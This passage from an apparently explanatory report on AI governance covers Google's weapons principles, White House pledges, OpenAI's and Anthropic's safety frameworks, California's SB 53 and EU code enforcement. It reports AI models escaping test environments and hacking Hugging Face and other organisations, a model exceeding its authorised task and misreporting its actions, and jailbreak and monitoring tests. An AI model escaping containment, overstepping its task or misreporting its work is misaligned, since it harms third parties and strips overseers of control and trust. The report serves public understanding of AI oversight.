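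Turner also wrote a 25-page alternative. Under his proposal, Google's AI could not select and attack targets without human control over each attack, and a neutral auditor would check compliance. Seven senior employees would review military contracts. Executives could overrule them, but would have to disclose this in a yearly report to all AI staff. Hassabis sent the proposal to two senior policy employees, but Turner says they never gave him an answer. Turner accepts that the Pentagon would have rejected these terms.

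More people left after the deal. Collins (2026), in *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*, reports that a Google director resigned over the military contracts in June and DeepMind engineer Sofia Liguori followed in October. The BBC spoke that month to several others who had left or objected, as quoted in Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026). Google kept the contract, although in 2018 it had given up one worth a few million dollars after about 4,000 people signed a petition. This time fewer people had signed, the government had shown it would punish a supplier for refusing, and rivals had already agreed to similar terms.

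No outsider could enforce the code in either year. By contrast, a certifier can suspend an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and New York City can fine an employer that fails to publish a bias audit. Google's executives decided what the principles meant and changed them without needing anyone else's consent. Staff could resign and journalists could embarrass the company, but both first had to find out what it was doing. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that The Intercept had to sue to get the military's records on its dealings with Google and three other AI companies.

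### The case for the code

Hassabis has argued that nobody can draw "bright-line principles years in advance", because the lines will probably end up in the wrong places. The argument has some force, since few people in 2018 were thinking about chatbots on classified networks. But it supports revising a rule openly and explaining why the old line was wrong, and Google never explained what was wrong with refusing to build weapons. Turner objects that a principle is useful precisely because it prevents people from talking themselves out of it later.

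The first version lasted more than six and a half years and seems to have cost Google money. Turner credits it for Google's 2018 decision to drop its bid for a $10 billion Pentagon contract, although Google also said at the time that it lacked some of the required certifications. The decisions on face recognition and credit scoring are better evidence, because Google's reports link them directly to the principles and describe the reasoning. Google also set up committees that turned down business, which it would not have needed to do if it had wanted only good publicity.

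Publishing the code also made its weakening visible. Anyone could compare the two versions, an interviewer could ask Hassabis about the difference, and employees could quote the old wording to their managers. Google could have dropped private rules on weapons without anyone outside noticing. Turner's *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* concludes that society needs binding contracts, independent auditors and eventually laws, because it cannot rely on people inside companies to stand firm. But his account suggests that the events of 2018 still had some effect. It quotes a March 2026 New York Times report that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to depend on Google because it had dropped Project Maven and might back out again.

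## The 2023 White House pledges and company safety frameworks

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight promises about AI safety to the White House. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, many of them also promised to publish safety frameworks, which set out which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. Unlike Google's AI Principles, which the company wrote for itself, these promises were made to governments. But they carried no penalties, and both OpenAI and Anthropic later rewrote their frameworks to take rivals' actions into account. Even so, OpenAI delayed one model and shelved another on safety grounds in 2026.

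### The eight promises

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the pledges in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple in July 2024. The companies said they intended to keep the pledges until laws covered the same subjects.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for public evidence that the companies had kept their promises. The table gives the average score for each promise.

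| What the companies promised | Average score |
|---|---|
| Test models by attacking them or trying to misuse them ("red-teaming"), with help from outside experts | 35% |
| Share information about risks with governments and other companies | 53% |
| Protect unreleased model weights, the numbers a model learns in training | 17% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Mark AI-generated sound and images so that people can recognise them | 92% |
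| Publish models' capabilities, limitations and safety results | 64% |
| Research risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy | 55% |
| Apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer, and educate the public | 35% |

The July 2023 text covered only models more powerful than any already available, including GPT-4. In September the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the signing company's own best. Under a literal reading, a company that never improved on its best model had promised very little. Wang and colleagues sensibly ignored this limit and scored each company's flagship model.

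### How the study worked

The researchers divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored the 16 companies on each, which gave 480 scores. They used only documents that the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every indicator separately and had to supply a source and a quotation each time. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and all four researchers discussed the rest.

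The two researchers agreed 76% of the time, but two people answering at random would agree about half the time. If both researchers awarded points at roughly the final rate, their agreement corrected for chance was about 0.5 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which is moderate. They blame much of the disagreement on the wording of the promises.

In the published abstract, Wang and colleagues report an average score of 52%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple scored lowest with 13%. The six highest scorers all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI.

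On securing model weights, the companies earned 8 of a possible 48 points, and 11 of them scored zero. (A chart in the paper gives Palantir full marks, which would raise the average from 17% to 23%, but the text lists Palantir among the zeros.)

Bug bounties show how the scoring worked. Many software companies run these programmes, which pay outsiders who find security flaws, and the signatories promised to "include AI systems in their existing bug bounty programs". Adobe earned the point because it had extended its programme to Firefly, its image generator. Salesforce cited its own programme as evidence of compliance but did not earn the point, because it did not specify that the programme covered AI. Seven of the 16 companies earned the point.

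Google, Meta and Microsoft were among the seven companies that made the first pledges. A year later, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* pointed out that the three companies' bug bounty programmes excluded jailbreaks, so someone who found a way to make a chatbot explain a nerve agent might have received no reward. The companies had still kept the promise as written, because it did not specify which flaws a bounty had to cover.

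### What the scores measure

A company that disclosed nothing scored zero, even if it had done what it promised. Only the promise on public reporting required companies to publish anything, so the study measures disclosure as well as conduct. Apple may well have a programme to detect employees who steal secrets, and good reasons not to describe it. The 17% score for weight security is therefore weak evidence that companies left their models unprotected. But at least one company earned each of the three points, so companies could disclose something useful without helping thieves.

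The highest score had the opposite problem. Anthropic got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images because it made no models that produce them. The eight companies that did make such models averaged 84%.

Vague promises are hard to score even when the evidence is public. The companies promised to work on "protecting children". Wang and colleagues gave Meta that point for working with two child-protection organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. They gave credit for constructive steps and did not subtract points for contrary ones. Another team could have counted the encryption against Meta and given it a zero.

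The scores also don't show whether the pledges changed what companies did. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight 45%, but the researchers suspect that the early signers' existing practices fit the pledges better. To measure the effect of signing, they would have needed scores from before July 2023. They recommend that companies publish a report six months after making such commitments, including any steps they would not otherwise have taken.

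### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, France's Mistral AI and China's Zhipu. They agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each company would set thresholds beyond which the risk of severe harm from a model was intolerable and explain how it would keep the risk below them. If it could not keep the risk below them, it would not develop or release the model. The commitments made no exception for a company whose rivals were less careful, but they largely let the companies choose their own thresholds.

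At least nine of the 16 met the deadline, including Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. xAI published a draft and promised a final version within three months, but did not release it until August 2025. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) lists 12 published frameworks, two of them from companies that signed after the summit. The list includes none from Mistral AI or Zhipu.

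Stelling and colleagues graded the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. Most frameworks set no numerical limit on acceptable risk and did not specify which capabilities would make the company pause development. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, graded eight companies on safety more broadly. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind a C and the others a D or D−.

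### How a framework works

OpenAI's handling of its model Astra in the summer of 2026 is an unusually well-documented example. The company's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a "High" and a "Critical" threshold for each of three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

A model reaches the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems and write working attacks without human help. It also reaches the threshold if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target when given only a general goal.

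OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the tests. Astra scored 100% on a public benchmark that asks models to exploit known flaws. Because it might have seen those flaws in its training data, OpenAI built another test from 20 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. Astra exploited far more of them than OpenAI's previous model did, and in the process found and used two previously unreported flaws. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of an operating system. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the threshold, but this still required a judgment about how many systems count as "many".

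Crossing the threshold required OpenAI to have stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. In one set of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for the previous model. About one in 12 still got through, so OpenAI added filters and monitoring, and at first restricted the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

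OpenAI also worried that Astra might attack something on its own initiative. It gave models very hard or impossible hacking tasks and left security systems nearby as bait. The previous model targeted the bait in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. But if OpenAI ran 200 such tests, Astra's true rate could still be as high as 1.5% by the statistical rule of three, and Astra might behave differently if it recognised the bait.

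Under the framework, a group of OpenAI staff reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. On 1 September OpenAI announced that the safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI had written the threshold, run most of the tests, judged the safeguards and made the decision, so this was first-party assessment at every step.

### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

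Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, defining levels of safeguards, called AI Safety Levels, for increasingly dangerous models. The original text, as quoted by PC Gamer, required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. Anthropic could always revise the policy, and in an early revision it warned that it might lower its requirements if a rival went ahead without equivalent safeguards.

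Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 2026, is the ninth version and lists the changes made in each. Some of those changes made the policy easier to comply with. In October 2024 Anthropic extended the normal interval between full assessments from three months to six. On 14 May 2025 it stopped requiring its third level of security to withstand sophisticated insiders, and later that month it put that level into effect for the first time. Anthropic said the main danger at that level came from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, not from an employee stealing the model. That may be right, but the timing makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether Anthropic dropped the requirement because it had a better analysis of the risk or because doing so was convenient.

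The February 2026 rewrite was much bigger. Anthropic separated its own commitments from its recommendations for the whole industry, and no longer promised to meet those recommendations alone. It gave three main reasons (Anthropic, 2026).

One reason Anthropic gave was that the thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests did not prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials with people took so long that more powerful models were available before the results came in. Anthropic also blamed a political climate that favoured competitiveness over safety. Finally, it said that no company could put some safeguards in place alone, citing a RAND report that described protecting a model against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

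Anthropic argued that it should consider rivals because the danger to the public depends on what all developers do. If it stopped while others continued, it said, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful companies would lose the ability to do safety research on the best models.

Anthropic's current policy can require it to delay a model in two situations. Suppose it builds a model that could replace all its researchers. If there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, Anthropic must make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or wait. If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic must match their safety or wait. But if three competitors have such a model and one of them cannot make the argument, neither rule applies. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other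 cases, but the policy does not require it to.

In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund call version 3.0 the policy's most significant update yet. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments", but credits it for admitting this instead of quietly breaking a promise later.

The dispute is largely about what a pause by one company would achieve. Anthropic assumes that rivals would carry on. A critic can reply that a leading developer that stopped at great cost would give governments much better evidence of danger than another report. Anthropic never tested this under its old policy, because it rewrote the policy before reaching the levels it considered hardest to meet alone.

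The new version does require Anthropic to tell outsiders more. It must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. If a report relies heavily on comparisons with rivals, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, must approve it. About once a year, an outside reviewer is supposed to check whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but this review, like an audit under ISO/IEC 42001, covers only procedure.

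### OpenAI's limits and its rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) rated models from "low" to "critical" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had originally said it would not release any model above "medium", but that under the framework's April 2025 revision it would consider releasing even a "critical" one if a rival had already released a similar model.

The 2023 limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, while the 2025 thresholds describe what a model can do before safeguards are applied, so the two are not directly comparable. A model with "high" capability and excellent safeguards might have passed under either version. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the revision strengthened the requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" a risk.

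The clause on rivals is harder to defend as a clarification. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI updates safety rules amid AI race*, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without similar protections, but promises to do so cautiously. It would have to confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

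| Version | When the company would hold back | What rivals' conduct changes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | It would pause training if safeguards fell behind | It could loosen the rules in an extreme emergency |
| Anthropic, 2026 | It must delay only if it is clearly ahead, or if every rival at that level is careful | One careless rival can remove the duty to delay |
| OpenAI, 2023 | It would not release a model above "medium" risk after safeguards | No stated exception |
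| OpenAI, 2025 | "High" models need safeguards before release, and "Critical" ones during development too | It may lower its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards |

Both companies therefore reserve the right to relax their safeguards if a competitor is reckless. Each exception is reasonable on its own, since a safeguard achieves less when the public can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. But together the exceptions could weaken everyone's rules, because a release by the least careful developer would give the others a reason to lower their standards, and each could then cite the others' lower standards to justify its own.

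### The pauses of August and September 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced on 18 August that the company had responded with a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful actions) on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI was also still holding back its largest planned training run.

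OpenAI attributed the pause to the break-in and to early evidence that Astra, which was not involved in the break-in, might reach the Critical threshold. The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt further development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI went ahead with some training and testing of Astra under the new security rules but kept a significant number of other jobs on hold. The large run resumed on 28 August.

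These measures were expensive, and a company interested only in appearances could have chosen cheaper ones. OpenAI estimated that monitoring alone added about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

But the written rules were probably only part of the reason. A developer whose models have just hacked another company has strong reason to secure its systems even without a framework. OpenAI also said it needed a broader approach than the one in its framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was already rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023.

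Outsiders could confirm very little of this. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official who said OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of the delay. The quote confirms that OpenAI gave notice, but not which training runs stopped or whether the new controls worked. Even the state of OpenAI's safety staff was disputed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, describes a Financial Times report that the company had disbanded in July its team for assessing catastrophic risks, while OpenAI insisted that the team remained.

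The August pause was also a small test of whether rivals would follow. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic said its guardrails already prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause. Anthropic may have been right about its own models, but it had also found evidence that they had broken into real systems during tests.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reports that the company again halted training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September until 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

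### The model OpenAI did not release

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that it did worse than the previous model in two evaluations, one testing whether it stayed within its authorised task and the other whether it reported its actions accurately.

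OpenAI's decision to give up a finished model is probably the best evidence that a developer's own standards can stop a product. OpenAI had expected the model to run ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, and the company was in a close race with Anthropic and Google. It named the tests that the model had failed, whereas Google officially attributed its withdrawal from the drone contest to a lack of resources.

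OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is weaker evidence for its published framework. From what OpenAI has disclosed, the model failed tests of its behaviour and did not cross a new capability threshold. The company could have lowered the passing standard for those tests, and outsiders would have had difficulty noticing. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hold the model back, because a coding agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it did is a bad product.

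Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, praises OpenAI's decision but argues that a private company should not be the one to make it. The same people could decide differently next time, when a rival has just launched something better. OpenAI seems to want firmer procedures too. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published the day it shelved the model, proposes requiring developers to document their safety arguments before continuing any reinforcement learning on their most advanced models. A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

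### Anthropic declares a threshold crossed

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The threshold is meant to identify when AI speeds up AI research so much that other dangers could develop very quickly. One way to meet it is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" progress at twice the fastest sustained rate it has seen without significant help from AI. It must also be plausible that automated research is a major cause and that progress will accelerate further.

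In Anthropic's example, better algorithms and more computing normally make training nine times as effective in a year. Doubled progress would fit two such years into one, making training 81 times as effective (9 × 9).

Anthropic said it had based its decision on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A company that wanted to avoid the threshold could have waited for proof, or relied more on its July revision, under which steady progress does not count even if it would have been much slower without AI. Anthropic instead declared the threshold met, in a document for which it can be liable if the document misleads investors.

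But the admission may also have been good for business, because the company is about to sell shares and investors may be pleased to read that its technology is improving unusually fast. Outsiders could not repeat the calculation, because it depends on internal data and forecasts. However, the evaluator METR, which saw some of the data, had estimated five days earlier that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled.

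Under the 2023 policy, a dangerous new capability could have forced a pause until safeguards were ready, but crossing this threshold now mainly leads to more scrutiny. If Anthropic leaves important information out of a public risk report on such models, it must let an outside reviewer see the full version and publish an assessment. It also plans to log and analyse all its critical development work and to run ambitious security projects. It would have to delay a model only in the two situations described earlier, and it could hardly claim a clear lead while OpenAI was releasing models of similar strength.

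### Where frameworks are now a legal duty

Since 1 January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has required the largest developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. This applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state and explain any major change to the framework within 30 days. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is little money for OpenAI or Google. The law also protects employees who report catastrophic risks. This may matter more than the fines, because employees are often the only people who can see whether a company is following its rules.

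New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties and sets up a state office to oversee them. The act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

Under SB 53, a developer still chooses its own thresholds and safeguards, just as a company certified under ISO/IEC 42001 chooses its own tolerance for risk. The state can punish a company for violating its framework, but not for writing a weak one.

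Vague wording can also protect a company in a legal dispute. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model with "High" cybersecurity capability but without the protections against misbehaviour that its framework called for. OpenAI replied that those protections were necessary only if the model could also act independently for long periods, and conceded that its wording was ambiguous.

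Anthropic and OpenAI now keep their legal compliance partly separate from their voluntary promises. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which applies parts of its Preparedness Framework to the Californian law and to a European code of practice. It covers loss of control, incident reporting and changes to the framework itself. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework also includes internal practices that go beyond what the law requires. If a company leaves a voluntary promise out of its legal framework, California may be unable to enforce it, and the company could drop it, as Anthropic dropped its promise to pause.

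## The European Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

The European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary, as it was with the White House pledges, but the AI Act imposes the underlying duties on every company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that break those duties. By December it was considering formal investigations of two signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic.

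### The duties and the three chapters

Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had to document them for the authorities and for businesses that build on them, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025) notes that some open models qualify for limited exemptions.

Providers of the most advanced models, which the Act describes as posing "systemic risk", must also test the models (including with simulated attacks), reduce the risk of large-scale harm, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold.

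The code offers one way to meet these duties. Its transparency chapter contains a form for documenting a model. The copyright chapter requires signatories to obey websites' machine-readable instructions not to copy their content, and to handle complaints from authors and artists. The safety and security chapter, by far the longest, applies only to models with systemic risk. Signatories must write a safety framework, test each model, decide whether the risks are acceptable, and send an unredacted report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists four risks that need particular attention: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

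Thirteen independent experts drafted the code, with comments from companies, campaign groups and researchers (World Internet Conference, 2025). The Future of Life Institute's online copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter* includes a statement by the experts who led work on that chapter. They had assumed it would cover only about 5 to 15 companies, and warned that the computing threshold could soon cover hundreds of models. They also wanted 100 staff for the AI Office's safety unit and a channel for whistleblowers. The AI Office had opened such a channel by the time enforcement began, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

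### Who signed and who refused

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories to the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Google signed despite warning that the rules could slow approvals and expose trade secrets.

Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. It said that other parts of the code would harm innovation and that the copyright rules went too far. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are also not on the list of signatories and do not appear to have explained why.

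### What a signature changes

The European Commission focuses on whether signatories follow the code. A company that does not sign must report its own measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the law. The Commission's *General FAQ* suggests a "gap analysis" that compares those measures with the code's. The company may also face more requests for information and for access to its models. This applies to Meta for all its duties and to xAI for transparency and copyright. Signatories can withdraw at any time.

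A company that signs the code can use it to demonstrate compliance, and has a strong argument because the Commission and the member states' representatives have endorsed the code as adequate. But signing does not bring the presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonised standard, so the Commission can decide against the company without having to overcome a legal presumption. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the Commission had not yet requested standards for general-purpose models.

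The Commission also cannot fine a company merely for breaking the code. If a signatory skipped an outside evaluation without a valid excuse, the Commission would have to find that the company had broken the Act before fining it, for example because the company's own tests were too weak. However, the Commission must take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

### Commitment 8, from text to evidence

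Commitment 8 concerns who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. The table shows how a large company can meet the commitment's main requirement and gives examples of evidence the AI Office might request. The code does not prescribe those examples.

| Responsibility | Who should have it | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Overseeing risk management | A board committee or another suitable independent body | The committee's minutes |
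| Managing the risks | Executives who run the research or products that create them | A list of the managers responsible for each model |
| Supporting and monitoring that work | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or products | The executive's job description and budget |
| Checking that the work is adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside help "as appropriate" | Audit reports and the company's replies |

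The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published on 28 October 2026, examines how to interpret these requirements. It analyses their wording, legal context and purpose, compares them with practice in other safety-critical industries, and provides a detailed checklist. It focuses on the division of responsibilities because that most needs clarification. Companies had signed the code more than a year before this guidance appeared.

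The AI Office can easily verify that a company's head of research and chief risk officer are different people, but it is harder to find out whether the risk officer ever wins an argument between them, such as whether to delay a release for another month of tests. The code requires "appropriate" staff, money, information and computing power for everyone with these responsibilities, but sets no minimum. It also requires companies to promote a "healthy risk culture", which they might demonstrate with anonymous surveys showing that staff feel able to raise concerns. A record of the risk officer's past requests and which ones the company granted would probably be more informative.

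The commitment could still help settle factual disputes, such as the one over whether OpenAI had disbanded its catastrophic risk team. The AI Office can ask OpenAI who now does that work and with what resources.

Companies judge their models against acceptance criteria that they write themselves, as Verfassungsblog (2025) points out. This is also the main weakness of ISO/IEC 42001, but the code gives the authorities much more evidence about the model. Each report must include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from every relevant test. If a model misbehaved in 5% of its test runs, there would be a 77% chance that none of the five samples showed it. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and with 100 that chance would fall below 1%.

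### When a company can do without outside evaluators

Signatories must have qualified, independent outside evaluators test a model for systemic risk, with two exceptions. One covers a model that is at least about as safe as an earlier "safe reference model". Any model already on the market when the code appeared can serve as the reference, unless there are reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable, so the reference may never have passed an outside test. But the new model must score no higher than the reference on relevant capability tests, apart from minor increases that add no material risk. Developers should therefore find it hard to use this exception for their most powerful new models.

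The other exception applies when a company has looked for evaluators early and failed to appoint any. A public call open for 20 working days counts as an adequate search. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable, and justify the missing evaluation in its report to the AI Office. This exception is easier to abuse, because a company that offered poor terms might find nobody willing to do the work.

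Under the code, evaluators should get access to the model's internal workings where appropriate, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The suitable time for most tests is at least 20 working days, so a search for evaluators followed by an evaluation could take about eight weeks. A company may not store or analyse test runs without the evaluators' permission, which makes it harder to prepare a model for the next round.

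### Checks on compliance

The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compared the practices of eight companies with these rules in November 2025. Its related comparison, *Risk Governance* (2025), found that OpenAI's framework required independent security audits for highly capable models. The framework of xAI, which had signed the safety chapter, mentioned neither internal nor external audits. This omission did not necessarily break the code, because the AI Office had promised to treat signatories as acting in good faith while they implemented the commitments.

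Such comparisons depend on what companies publish, and only the AI Office receives the unredacted reports. No outside body appears to have published a full check of how well the signatories comply. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter to EU leaders in which three campaign and research groups argue that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. The groups want the EU to be able to verify claims about test results and computing power.

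### Too weak or too strict

Critics who think the drafters weakened the code can point to several changes. Earlier drafts contained key performance indicators, measurable targets that would have made failure easier to identify. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) replaced them with stronger reporting. That draft had 16 commitments for models with systemic risk and the final text has 10, though drafters can merge commitments without weakening them. A more substantial change concerns large-scale discrimination. Earlier drafts required every provider of an advanced model to assess this risk. The final version requires companies to consider it when they look for risks, but does not include it among the four risks they must always analyse.

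Meta's complaint that the code exceeds the law also has some basis. The Act requires companies to test advanced models, but its preamble allows "internal or independent external testing". The Act also does not require a risk officer who stays out of research, or any particular risk culture. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that refuses may have to compare its measures with the code's, so the code can become the benchmark even for companies that refuse, including Meta.

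Digital Watch's *GPAI Code of Practice creates legal uncertainty for non-signatories* reports that lawyers at William Fry also think the code leaves companies like Meta unsure of what to do. The lawyers consider its copyright rules stricter than before, but find too few safeguards against the misuse of third-party data. The copyright rules have left both xAI and many artists unhappy. Digital Watch's *EU AI Act begins as tech firms push back* reports that creative industry bodies have complained about how the EU is implementing the Act for general-purpose models.

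### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models, order changes, and restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, the same as for high-risk AI. The Commission can also fine a company solely for refusing to supply information or blocking a test, a lawyer at Sidley Austin told The Next Web.

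The Commission's first major cases arose from that summer's break-ins. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems on 16 July, five days before OpenAI acknowledged its role, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). Anthropic said on 31 July that its models had hacked three other organisations (Fortune, 2026). Foo reported that the Commission was already in talks with both companies (*EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*).

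Under the code, a company must report a serious cyberattack involving its model within five days of learning of the model's role. OpenAI informed both the AI Office and the public. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Act required a report in this case but may not require one in future cases.

By early September the AI Office had asked more than 30 AI companies whether their models run in environments they cannot break out of, how outsiders evaluate the models, and how the companies monitor their use. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported in October that the Commission was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), the two companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient. In November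 the AI Office asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission could open formal investigations that month. Two days later, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the decision might be delayed until January and that the Commission was still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commission had not found that either company had broken the law.

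### Does the Act cover a test that escapes?

The Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Its definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used only for research before release, according to a legal commentary in Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026). OpenAI has said that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face attack. If the Act did not cover that model, it did not require OpenAI to assess the model's risks or report what the model did.

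The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which could be read to include the break-in because Hugging Face's servers are part of the real world. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told MLex (2026) that the Act cannot leave a "regulatory black hole" when an agent escapes. However, the Act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, carried out to gather data. OpenAI had not planned to test anything on Hugging Face, so an accidental break-in fits that definition poorly.

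Another argument for the Commission is that using a model internally might count as placing it on the market. Months before the break-ins, *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) identified four ways to read the Act as covering internal use, but warned that the exception for scientific research was complex. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) also cautions companies against assuming that models they keep in-house are exempt. The argument is stronger if employees rely on a model for everyday work than if they only test it.

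The Commission also considers that a model's life cycle begins with its main training run, so the duties for a model on the market extend back to its development. Signatories to the code also accept that they should manage risks before release. These duties could matter for GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the Hugging Face attack, if OpenAI had already put it on the European market. They are less useful for a model that OpenAI never intended to release.

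The wording of the exemption favours the companies, but the exemption seems intended to let developers experiment without endangering the public, which favours the Commission. The Commission told MLex that it would decide case by case. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty". He wants the Act updated if the exemption turns out to cover models that break out of their tests.

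## The 2026 White House Accord and its external auditors

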